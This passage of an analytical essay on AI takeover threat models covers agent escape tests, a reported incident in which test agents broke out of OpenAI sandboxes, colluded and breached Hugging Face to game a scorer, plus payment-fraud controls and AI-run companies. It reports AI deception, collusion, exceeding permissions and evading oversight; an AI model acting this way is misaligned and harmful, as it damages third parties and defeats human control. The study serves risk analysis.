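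Most companies had not gone nearly this far in mid-2025, when the consulting firm McKinsey ran the survey behind *The State of AI in 2025*. About 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said theirs were experimenting with them. In any single function, such as IT or finance, no more than 10% were scaling them up. These shares are probably higher now. The survey also gives little information about what agents are permitted to do, since a company that "uses agents" may only let them draft emails.

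In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that competition pushes people to hand over more and more to AI systems and makes it hard to take anything back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper is mostly about rivalry between countries. In their view, a large group of tireless AI agents can rival a skilled workforce, which turns capital into labour. Whoever has more chips and better agents can therefore outcompete the rest.

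The same pressure acts on companies. Suppose the trading company and its closest rival each spend $10 million a year on office work and make a profit of $2 million. The rival gives most of the work to agents and cuts the cost to $4 million. It can then lower its fees by $5 million a year and still make a profit of $3 million. If the trading company matches those fees and keeps its staff, it loses $3 million a year. Its directors may therefore sign the contract for agents even if they have serious doubts about them.

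Taking work back from AI agents is harder than handing it over. After three years the old staff have left, and the agents have rewritten the procedures for their own use. New staff would need months of training, during which the company would have to keep the agents running. A director who becomes suspicious of the agents can revoke their credentials the same day, but then nobody can settle the next day's trades.

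This explains well why a company would be slow to take access back, but it doesn't show that the company couldn't. Companies recover from losing their main supplier or their whole IT department, usually at great expense. They can also pay for a fallback in advance, as they do with backup generators. And companies can lose business by being reckless as well as by being cautious, since a broker whose agent wrecks the ledger will lose its customers to one whose agent didn't. But the easiest remedy for a bad agent is to buy another one, which leaves people no closer to running the company themselves.

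Owners who delegate access to an agent have, at least in principle, a list of what they gave it, and they can cancel that access. If a system has taken its access, the owners have no such list and may not know there is anything to cancel. However, an intruder has to do things that legitimate accounts don't do, and this can set off alarms. The worst case for the owners is probably a mixture of the two, in which an agent uses a modest, legitimate account to take the rest of its access.

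### The UK institute's test

The best measurement of whether current models can do that comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

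AISI then built harder networks. It spent five months building the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a weak path for the models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network with no deliberately planted path of this kind.

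The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the cyber test in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
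| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts. That doesn't prove it always succeeds, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, twelve successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

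The low price may matter more than the success rate. A real company would be harder to break into than this simulation, but an attacker can try many companies. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against only one real network in fifty, at $168 per attempt, each success would cost about $8,400. A skilled human team would charge far more for a single attempt.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. No security team was watching the network, so nobody could notice the models and shut them out. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result doesn't mean a user of the public version could use it to break into a real company's network, partly because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off.

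These limits matter a lot if the threat is an outsider attacking a well-staffed bank. But in the company scenario, the agent already has an account on the network, so extra starting access makes the test more like the scenario. Safeguards that stop customers from using a model for hacking would help if they were on. The most serious limit is the lack of a security team, because 15 hours is long enough for alert people to respond.

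Other tests had less dramatic results. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, where GPT-6 Astra failed more often than it succeeded. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. This was a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top, "elite" category.

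AISI has also tested supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that companies download and install themselves. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects, but touched no real systems.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

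In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked real systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The attack arose from a test called ExploitGym, which contains 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof.

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers in the cloud) and turned off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't intend to release. According to Greenblatt's summary of the outside investigation (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI also sold that model to the public with its safeguards on.

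According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started during training in May, when agents that the company had meant to keep apart left notes for one another. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both problems at about that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to the ExploitGym test but advised that testing could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and crashed it. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response didn't yet understand how much the agents had been communicating.

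On 8 July the agents got past their isolation again, reached the internet and set up a new place to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents there by 13 July. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research.

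OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part in the exchange. But of 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent hundreds of assignments to others after taking over a stuck task from the agent that started the exchange. These made up about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. To collect information for the group, some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results. But cooperation often broke down, with agents ignoring requests to pause and getting in each other's way.

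On 10 July an agent found 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. On 11 July agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's own servers. In less than 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access on several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Most of these actions failed, but agents could replace a failed approach faster than a human attacker.

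Hugging Face investigated the attack largely with AI. Its staff first tried two of Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### The damage and the delay

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, its private network and its staff messaging system. They changed code in one private repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, but nobody accepted it. Hugging Face said in its first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had found no evidence of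 tampering with its public models and datasets.

The agents also got into accounts at other services. OpenAI initially counted four, each at a different service. One belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, noted that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

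OpenAI was slow to find out. After Hugging Face cut the agents off, they kept attacking OpenAI's research network, and on 19 July they gained administrator rights over a cluster of machines. This gave them access to tokens for the services that store OpenAI's cloud secrets and manage its cloud identities. Systems that manage other systems are useful to an attacker for this reason. An alarm that day led OpenAI to investigate.

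On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the break-in, and that is how OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

| Event | Date | Days until OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
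| Agents reach the internet during training | 26 May | 55 |
| Staff trace an alarm to ExploitGym | 27 June | 23 |
| Agents reach the internet again | 8 July | 12 |
| First commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 9 |
| Hugging Face announces the break-in | 16 July | 4 |

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, although no law required it to. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI used monitoring elsewhere that it hadn't applied to these tests. It has since said that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

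### What the agents were after

The outside investigation found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. For 198 of the 898 tasks, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer, and some of these tasks turned out to be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

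Many of the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that it shouldn't do real harm to outside systems and stopped. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. For a company, the "GO" message may be the most worrying detail, because the first agent accepted permission from an agent with no authority to grant it, when permission is supposed to come from authorised people.

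The agents were trying to get a better test result, not money or lasting control of Hugging Face, and the attack faded when many of their runs ended on 12 July. But a system trying to get money would also need cloud keys and administrator rights.

### A warning of takeover or a weak enclosure

Cotra took the incident as a sign that takeover is much closer than people assume. The newsletter Platformer quotes her as writing that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant a takeover that starts inside an AI company, where agents keep a hidden foothold and newer models join them while the company hands over more of its work. She was comparing the incident with the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. Her 50% is an impression of how far behaviour has moved, so it shouldn't be used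 in a calculation like the ones for the six assumptions.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also called the incident a wake-up call. In Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), he asks what people should expect from much more powerful models if OpenAI couldn't contain this one. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. Anthropic disclosed a related incident in April, in which an internal copy of Mythos gained access it wasn't supposed to have. A researcher discovered this when the model emailed him while he was having lunch in a park.

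Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was struck more by the weakness of the sandbox than by the models. She used to audit the safety of nuclear plant systems, where engineers often physically cut computers off from the internet. She told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure, and that this one wasn't truly sealed because OpenAI let the agents connect to a service for downloading software.

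OpenAI's later experiments partly support her. When it gave the model the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, its tendency to attack infrastructure in this test fell by a factor of more than 100. A company that buys an agent gets something closer to that version than to the one originally tested. Still, a company may run thousands of copies, and in July the discoveries of a few agents drew in hundreds of others. The drop is less reassuring if a single agent that starts an attack can draw in the rest.

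Khlaaf's criticism also applies to almost any company that uses agents. The weak enclosure in OpenAI's test was a mistake that OpenAI could have avoided by using machines with no outside connection, though this would have been less convenient. The trading company can't do that, because its agent has to send emails, pay suppliers and place orders.

The evidence about what the agents did is strong, since OpenAI and Hugging Face each investigated their own systems and found the same stolen credentials. The evidence about why they did it is weaker, because the outside investigators relied on messages and transcripts that OpenAI gave them. They had six days at the company and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and wrote that they couldn't rule out being misled by it. About 7% of the transcripts contained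 false entries made by the agents, although the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

These events make the second assumption in the company scenario much easier to believe than the first. Agents have taken administrator rights at two technology companies with security staff, and one of the companies needed the other's help to discover it. An agent at the trading company would probably have less to break into, because the company would already have given it most of the accounts it needed.

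## What the system could do in the company's name

An agent that holds the finance department's accounts still needs other people and institutions to act on its orders. The third of the six assumptions is that they will, because they take the agent's orders for the company's own. They already do this for routine business. A supplier ships a box of paper without asking who placed the order, though a payment of several million dollars has to pass checks by more people.

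### How a large payment leaves a company

Suppose the trading company buys servers for $5 million from a new supplier. A clerk adds the supplier's name and bank details to the accounting software. When the invoice arrives, the software matches it with the purchase order and the delivery record. The clerk then enters the payment, and somebody else approves it. Accountants call this dual control, and it prevents any single employee from both inventing a debt and paying it. Who approves the payment depends on the company's limits. A manager might approve payments up to $100,000 and the finance director up to $1 million, while anything larger needs two directors.

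The company's bank then checks the approvals, the balance and the sanctions lists, and looks for signs of fraud. EU rules also tie each approval to one amount and one payee, so changing either cancels the approval. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) calls this requirement dynamic linking. If the bank sends the money through Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large payments, the transfer is final once the payee's bank receives the credit. The company can ask for the money back, but the payee's bank doesn't have to agree.

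| Step | Who normally does it | Could an agent with the finance department's access do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a supplier's bank details | Clerk | Yes, unless somebody has to phone the supplier |
| Match the invoice to an order and a delivery | Clerk or software | Yes, in the records |
| Enter the payment | Clerk | Yes |
| Approve the payment | A manager or directors | Only if it also holds their credentials |
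| Check and send the money | The company's bank | No, though most of the checks are automatic |
| Return the money | The payee's bank | No |
| Compare the books with the bank statement | Accountant | Yes, if it keeps the books |

People inside the company have the best chance of stopping a bad payment when it comes up for approval. If the directors read what they approve, the agent has to persuade or deceive them. But if they have handed approvals to a second copy of the same agent to save time, the approval adds no independent judgement, even though it comes from a separate account. Limits on what the agent can pay without approval also need to include a daily total, since an agent allowed to pay $10,000 at a time can pay out $2 million in 200 payments.

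If the company denies authorising a payment, it may lose the money anyway. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that US states use for such payments, a bank can treat an order as the customer's own if the two had agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The company can avoid the loss by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had trusted with payments or anyone who got in through its own systems, but it could hardly prove that if its own AI agent sent the order.

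### Bangladesh Bank

Thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and obtained the credentials of an employee who used SWIFT, the system banks use to send one another payment messages. On Thursday 4 February 2016, they sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to pay out $951 million from Bangladesh Bank's account there. The orders reached the stage at which the New York Fed checked them.

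Das and Spicer, who reconstructed the theft for Reuters, found that the Fed first rejected all 35 payment orders because they didn't name the banks that would pass the money on. The thieves corrected the format and resent them. Five orders, worth $101 million, then went through automatically. These orders had the right format and valid credentials, and staff mainly checked for those and for breaches of sanctions or money-laundering rules.

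The orders were strange in other ways. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 orders in the previous eight months, none of them to an individual. The thieves sent about a month's worth in four hours, mostly to individuals. A credit card company might have noticed at once, but the New York Fed usually didn't check orders for unusual patterns until the day after they were sent.

A coincidence saved most of the rest of the money. The thieves were sending it to a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The match led staff to read the orders closely. A source quoted by Fortune (2016) complained that the Fed could not explain why it paid five of the corrected orders and stopped thirty.

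The Fed had sent Bangladesh Bank a question about 12 of the orders on Thursday evening, when it was nearly four in the morning in Dhaka and the weekend had begun. The thieves had disabled the printer that would have printed the message. When the staff in Dhaka discovered the theft on Saturday, they emailed an address that the Fed checked only on weekdays. Four days after the theft began, the Fed told them that it had alerted the other banks. By then, a bank handling the transfers had saved another $20 million by asking about a misspelling, "fundation" for "foundation".

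The thieves ended up with $81 million, or 8.5% of the amount they had tried to transfer. The New York Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline, and according to Financial Advisor the two banks agreed on a payment system with several levels of authentication.

Most of the thieves' problems arose because they were unfamiliar with the account. An agent that makes the trading company's payments every day would know the format and the suppliers' names. To catch it, somebody would have to check whether a payment made sense for the business, which the Fed did too late with the thieves' payments.

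### Bybit and Arup

People at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved the transaction used to rob it, whereas nobody at Bangladesh Bank approved the false orders. Bybit kept much of its customers' money in a wallet that needed at least three people to approve each transfer. According to the security company NCC Group, the signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer on 21 February 2025. Attackers had broken into a developer's computer at the firm that supplied the wallet software and altered the page that the signers saw. The transaction actually gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they took about $1.5 billion from it. The FBI blamed the North Korean state (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025).

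Bybit's signers gave valid signatures, but they all relied on the same false page, so the second and third signatures added almost no protection. If three signers each independently miss a bad transfer one time in ten, all three miss it only one time in a thousand. According to *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026), Bybit lacked an adequate independent way to check what a transaction would do before people approved it.

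The engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to fraudsters who faked a video meeting. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office got a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected fraud until he joined a video call and saw what looked like the officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. The employee sent the money in 15 transfers to five bank accounts and learned the truth only when he checked with head office. Arup said that nobody had broken into its systems. The fraudsters had no credentials and needed to deceive only one employee who had them.

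The trading company's directors could be fooled in either way. Their agent writes the summary they read before approving a payment, so it controls what they see, much as the altered page did at Bybit. The best protection is a check that doesn't pass through the agent. For example, a director could phone the supplier on a number from an old paper contract, or inspect the servers in person.

Attackers can sometimes steal funds without getting a withdrawal approved. *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* (2026) cites a preliminary account by Binance, another exchange, of a theft on 29 October 2026. According to that account, attackers bypassed the normal withdrawal process, reached the systems that sign Binance's transactions, and took 18,270 bitcoin from one of its wallets. Binance hasn't published enough detail to show which safeguard would have prevented the theft.

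### Why spending stolen money is harder than taking it

A thief can take a fortune by sending one order to one computer system. But to spend it, the thief needs other people to accept the money, and they may ask where it came from or give it back.

The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* traces the $81 million to four accounts in false names at the Manila branch of RCBC, a Philippine bank. The account holders withdrew $22.7 million on the Friday and left the rest there over the weekend. Late on Monday, a public holiday in the Philippines, Bangladesh Bank asked RCBC to freeze the accounts. RCBC's officials later said the request was badly formatted and not marked urgent, so it went unread for most of Tuesday. That morning, somebody moved nearly $58 million out. When RCBC froze the accounts in the evening, they held $68,305.

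Most of the money then went through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law didn't cover. The Daily Star says $18 million was recovered, while BSS's *Probe report in BB reserve heist case on Sept 14* (2026) puts the figure at about $15 million. Ten years after the theft, Bangladeshi police still hadn't given the court their report.

These thieves needed a branch that would open accounts in false names and an industry that asked few questions. A prompt reply from RCBC on Tuesday morning would have saved more than two thirds of the money. Cryptocurrency thieves depend less on banks. The FBI reported that Bybit's attackers had quickly turned some of the stolen cryptocurrency into bitcoin and other assets and spread it over thousands of addresses. It asked exchanges and other services to block those addresses. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about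 28% of the money could no longer be traced and less than 4% had been frozen. But the thieves still had to turn the rest into ordinary money before most sellers would accept it.

The defenders do better when the stolen currency has an operator or issuer who can intervene. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) collects cases in which the operators of a cryptocurrency network froze a suspect's account, once within two hours. In another case, an issuer destroyed about $2.4 million of stolen tokens in the attacker's wallet and created new ones for the victims. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this.

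An agent at the trading company could avoid much of this trouble, because sellers would gladly take an order from a real company with a real history and would see no sign that the money was stolen. That makes the company more useful to the agent than a stolen billion dollars, but only as long as the purchases look like the company's business. A trading firm can explain spending $5 million on servers, but its bank and suppliers would ask why it was spending $500 million.

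### How banks treat customers' agents

In October 2026 Morgan Stanley began to block outside AI agents that its customers were using, and three other large US banks, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi, restricted them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that banks were finding such agents inside customers' accounts. Usually the customer had given the agent a username and password, which breaks most banks' rules. Some agents had phoned call centres or seemed to do more than the customer had asked.

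The reports of disobedient agents came from unnamed sources. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank hadn't seen rogue agents on its platforms, and EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately confirm the detections. It may matter more that many banks can't tell whether an agent is following the customer's instructions. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart or know whether a customer had authorised them.

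Most banks allow or plan to allow AI agents read-only access, with which an agent can see a balance but can't move money. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) quotes JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as saying that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky". In August, the German bank Scalable Capital went further than read-only access and let customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. The customer has to approve each trade, and the AI can't make payments or withdraw money. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a standard way for an agent to identify itself and show that it has the customer's permission.

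Payment firms have been more welcoming to AI agents. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced schemes that give an agent its own card credentials, with limits set by the cardholder. The limits cap the damage from any one agent, and the separate credentials give the card company a record of which purchases an agent made.

Little of this would stop the trading company's agent. The October restrictions mainly cover outside software that logs in as a customer. Banks have long let large companies connect their own finance software and send hundreds of payments a day through it. If the directors put an agent in charge of that software, the bank sees an approved connection sending orders in the usual format. Banks could ask companies to declare which payments an agent started and require human approval above some amount. That would restore the second person in dual control, provided the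 approver looked at more than the agent's summary.

### Contracts made by software

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued, but it acts through people. Its directors appoint officers, such as a chief executive and a treasurer, who can commit it to deals. In Delaware, the legal home of most of the largest US companies, every director of a corporation must be human. Britain requires at least one human director. An AI can't sit on the trading company's board, but it can make contracts for the company.

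The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed its terms. Courts elsewhere have reached similar results. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led its software to trade with a customer's program at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and ordered the airline to pay a customer whom the chatbot had misled about a refund.

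These rules protect the other party to a deal, so a supplier can usually rely on an order from the trading company's agent. But a supplier who knows that the agent is exceeding its authority can't hold the company to the contract. For a large loan, a long lease or the sale of a subsidiary, the other party's lawyers normally ask for a board resolution and a named officer's signature, which the agent needs humans to provide.

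It also needs one to open a bank account. US banks have to identify a company's main owners, generally anyone with 25% or more, and at least one person who controls it. To get a tax number, a new company has to name a human being as its "responsible party". An agent that already uses the trading company's accounts doesn't face these checks, because the directors passed them years ago. It would face them if it set up a second company without the directors' knowledge, like the shell companies of Tegmark's Omega Team.

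### A company with no people in it

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a company could exist without any human owners. His *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form of US company whose owners are called members. The argument has four steps.

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rulebook, which commits the LLC to do whatever a certain program decides.
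3. The person transfers money or other property to the LLC.
4. The person resigns, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The LLC is still a legal person, so the program can now own property and make contracts through it. Under the model LLC law, a company with no members for 90 days in a row has to dissolve, but Bayern argues that this is a default rule, which the operating agreement can override. He has also described a version in which two LLCs own each other, so each has a member but no human members.

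Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the argument further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), a paper about legal entities that no human controls. He thought that such entities would do best in crime and terrorism, because nobody can imprison a program. Governments would find them hard to stop, he argued, because officials often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another state or country with easier rules. States also earn fees from registering companies, so they have little reason to be strict. In March 2025 the US Treasury made it harder for officials to know who controls a company by dropping a requirement that American companies report their real owners to the government.

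The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the statutes. LLC law assumes that a company has members, and Scherer doubted that a judge would let a gap in the wording create a new kind of legal person. Bayern defended his reading in 2019. No court appears to have decided the question, but a judge dealing with a harmful company that had no members would have good reason to side with Scherer.

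Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, which prevents courts and agencies from declaring a program a person. These laws do much less about a program that works through a company, because the company is already a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address more of the problem by also barring AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

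Even that bill would leave a gap, because the trading company's directors could still lawfully sign whatever their agent gives them, and nothing in company law makes them understand it. Directors do have a duty to oversee the business, and shareholders can sue them for neglecting it, but usually only after the damage is done. The company with no members raises an interesting legal question, but it is the lesser danger, because an AI can do more with a company that has respectable, inattentive directors than with an empty one that any bank would question.

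### Hiring people

An AI model has no body, but it could use a company's money to pay people to sign leases, install machines and talk to officials. The trading company spends $10 million a year on office work. If its agent controlled that budget, it could employ 60 people at $120,000 each, pay a lobbying firm $40,000 a month and buy 1,500 hours of lawyers' time at $900 an hour. It would have enough left for about 19,000 errands at $50 each.

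That much lobbying can help a company a lot but gives it very little influence over a country. Companies and other groups spent about $4.4 billion on federal lobbying in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in US politics. The agent's lobbying firm would account for roughly one dollar in every 9,000 of that. Lobbyists in Washington also have to register and name their clients, so rivals and journalists can see who is paying.

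Hiring someone for an errand requires no such formality. In 2023, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4, outside evaluators tested whether the model could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test showed that the model could talk a person into helping, but not that it could organise the whole job alone, because a researcher had operated the website for it.

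Agents no longer need that researcher. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. When Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, offered his services there, he found mostly publicity work for AI start-ups and earned nothing. An agent with a company's name and payroll has much better options, since it can hire through an ordinary recruitment agency and write to staff from an ordinary work email address.

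People sometimes work for employers they have never met. Christina Chapman, an American, kept dozens of laptops running in her Arizona home so that North Korean workers abroad could pose as US residents. According to the US Justice Department, the scheme got them jobs at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. People who act for a hidden employer take risks that the employer doesn't. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

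### What hired people could notice or refuse

Someone who installs servers sees very little of what they are for. An accountant sees much more, and an outside auditor can ask the bank how much money is in the account. This kind of check led to the collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in June 2020. Its auditor, EY, refused to sign the accounts because €1.9 billion appeared not to exist, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. However, EY had approved the accounts in several earlier years without catching the problem.

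The more people an agent hires, the more likely one of them is to report it. If each employee has a 1% chance a year of noticing something wrong and telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63% with 100 employees and 95% with 300. These figures assume that the employees judge independently. If they all see only harmless pieces of the work, or all believe the same false explanation, adding more people raises the chance of a report much less. Money can also encourage reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases.

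People in the middle of a chain of command often do what they believe their superiors want. The manager of the RCBC branch on Jupiter Street told Philippine senators that she had acted on instructions from senior officials and was being made a scapegoat. The bank dismissed her, and a court convicted her of money laundering in 2019. An employee of the trading company who got an odd order from the treasurer's address would be in a similar position and wouldn't know whether the treasurer had written it.

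Authorities may also fail to act on a report. The *Financial Times* and a lawyer inside Wirecard raised the alarm well before the company collapsed, and in 2019 Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against the newspaper's journalists. An agent that ran a profitable and apparently respectable company might get the same benefit of the doubt.

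## How much money the system could earn by doing business

The fourth assumption is that the system multiplies its resources. The trading company spends $10 million a year on office work and makes $2 million in profit, far too little to buy lasting power over a country. An agent that wanted such power would first have to make the company, or a business of its own, much richer.

### The Omega Team

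The most detailed account of how an AI could earn money by doing business is fiction. Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* (2017) reprints Tegmark's story of the Omega Team, researchers at a technology company who secretly build an AI called Prometheus. The researchers direct Prometheus throughout. They choose the businesses, buy the advertising and hire the staff, and they keep it on computers with no internet connection because they don't trust it. So the story is useful for thinking about how much money a superintelligence could make, but it doesn't show one making money against its owners' wishes.

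The team switches Prometheus on one Friday morning. By nightfall it has redesigned itself several times, and the team puts it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies pay strangers small sums for jobs such as transcribing recordings or labelling pictures. Prometheus can do about half of the types of job there. It writes a small program for each type, and the team runs these programs on rented Amazon computers under thousands of false names. Every dollar spent on computers brings in more than two, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the team can double its money three times a day. The programs soon start to use up the available work, and the team can't earn more than about $1 million a day without drawing attention.

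The next plan is to sell computer games. The team expects to spend $1 million on computing for a game and earn $250 million from it in a week. But a game has to run on the customer's computer, and a security specialist warns that Prometheus could use the game to escape. The team chooses animated series instead, because people only watch them. The first episode of each series is free and the others cost 49 cents each.

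| Stage of the story | Income |
|---|---|
| First weekend, from piecework | About $1 million a day |
| One month after the media website opens | $10 million a day |
| Two months | More than Netflix |
| Three months | Over $100 million a day |

The media company hides where the series come from by claiming to buy them from small studios in places such as Yakutsk in Siberia, which few journalists would bother to visit. The studios are shell companies, set up mainly to hide who is behind them. Their few employees handle marketing and administration, and tell anyone who asks that the production team works somewhere else. Real screenwriters, hired as cover, know nothing about Prometheus. Other shell companies own new data centres, whose staff believe they are running an ordinary cloud business.

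This secrecy depends on loyal people who know the truth and can sign documents, open accounts and recruit everyone else. An AI agent acting alone would have no such allies.

### Compounding and saturation

Money that doubles every eight hours grows by a factor of 2^(1/8), or about 9%, each hour and becomes eight times larger each day. Growing from a starting sum M₀ to a target M takes 8 × log₂(M/M₀) hours. Turning $10,000 into $1 million therefore takes about 53 hours (8 × log₂(100), or 8 × 6.64), and turning the million into a billion would take another 80. Just over eleven days from the start, the total would pass $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, so the doubling has to stop well before then.

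The growth stops because of saturation, the point at which a way of making money can't absorb more investment at the same return. The story doesn't give the team's starting sum, but suppose it was $10,000 and the maximum profit was $1 million a day.

| Time | Money if the doubling never stopped | Money with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 2 days | $640,000 | $640,000 |
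| 3 days | $5.1 million | $1.6 million |
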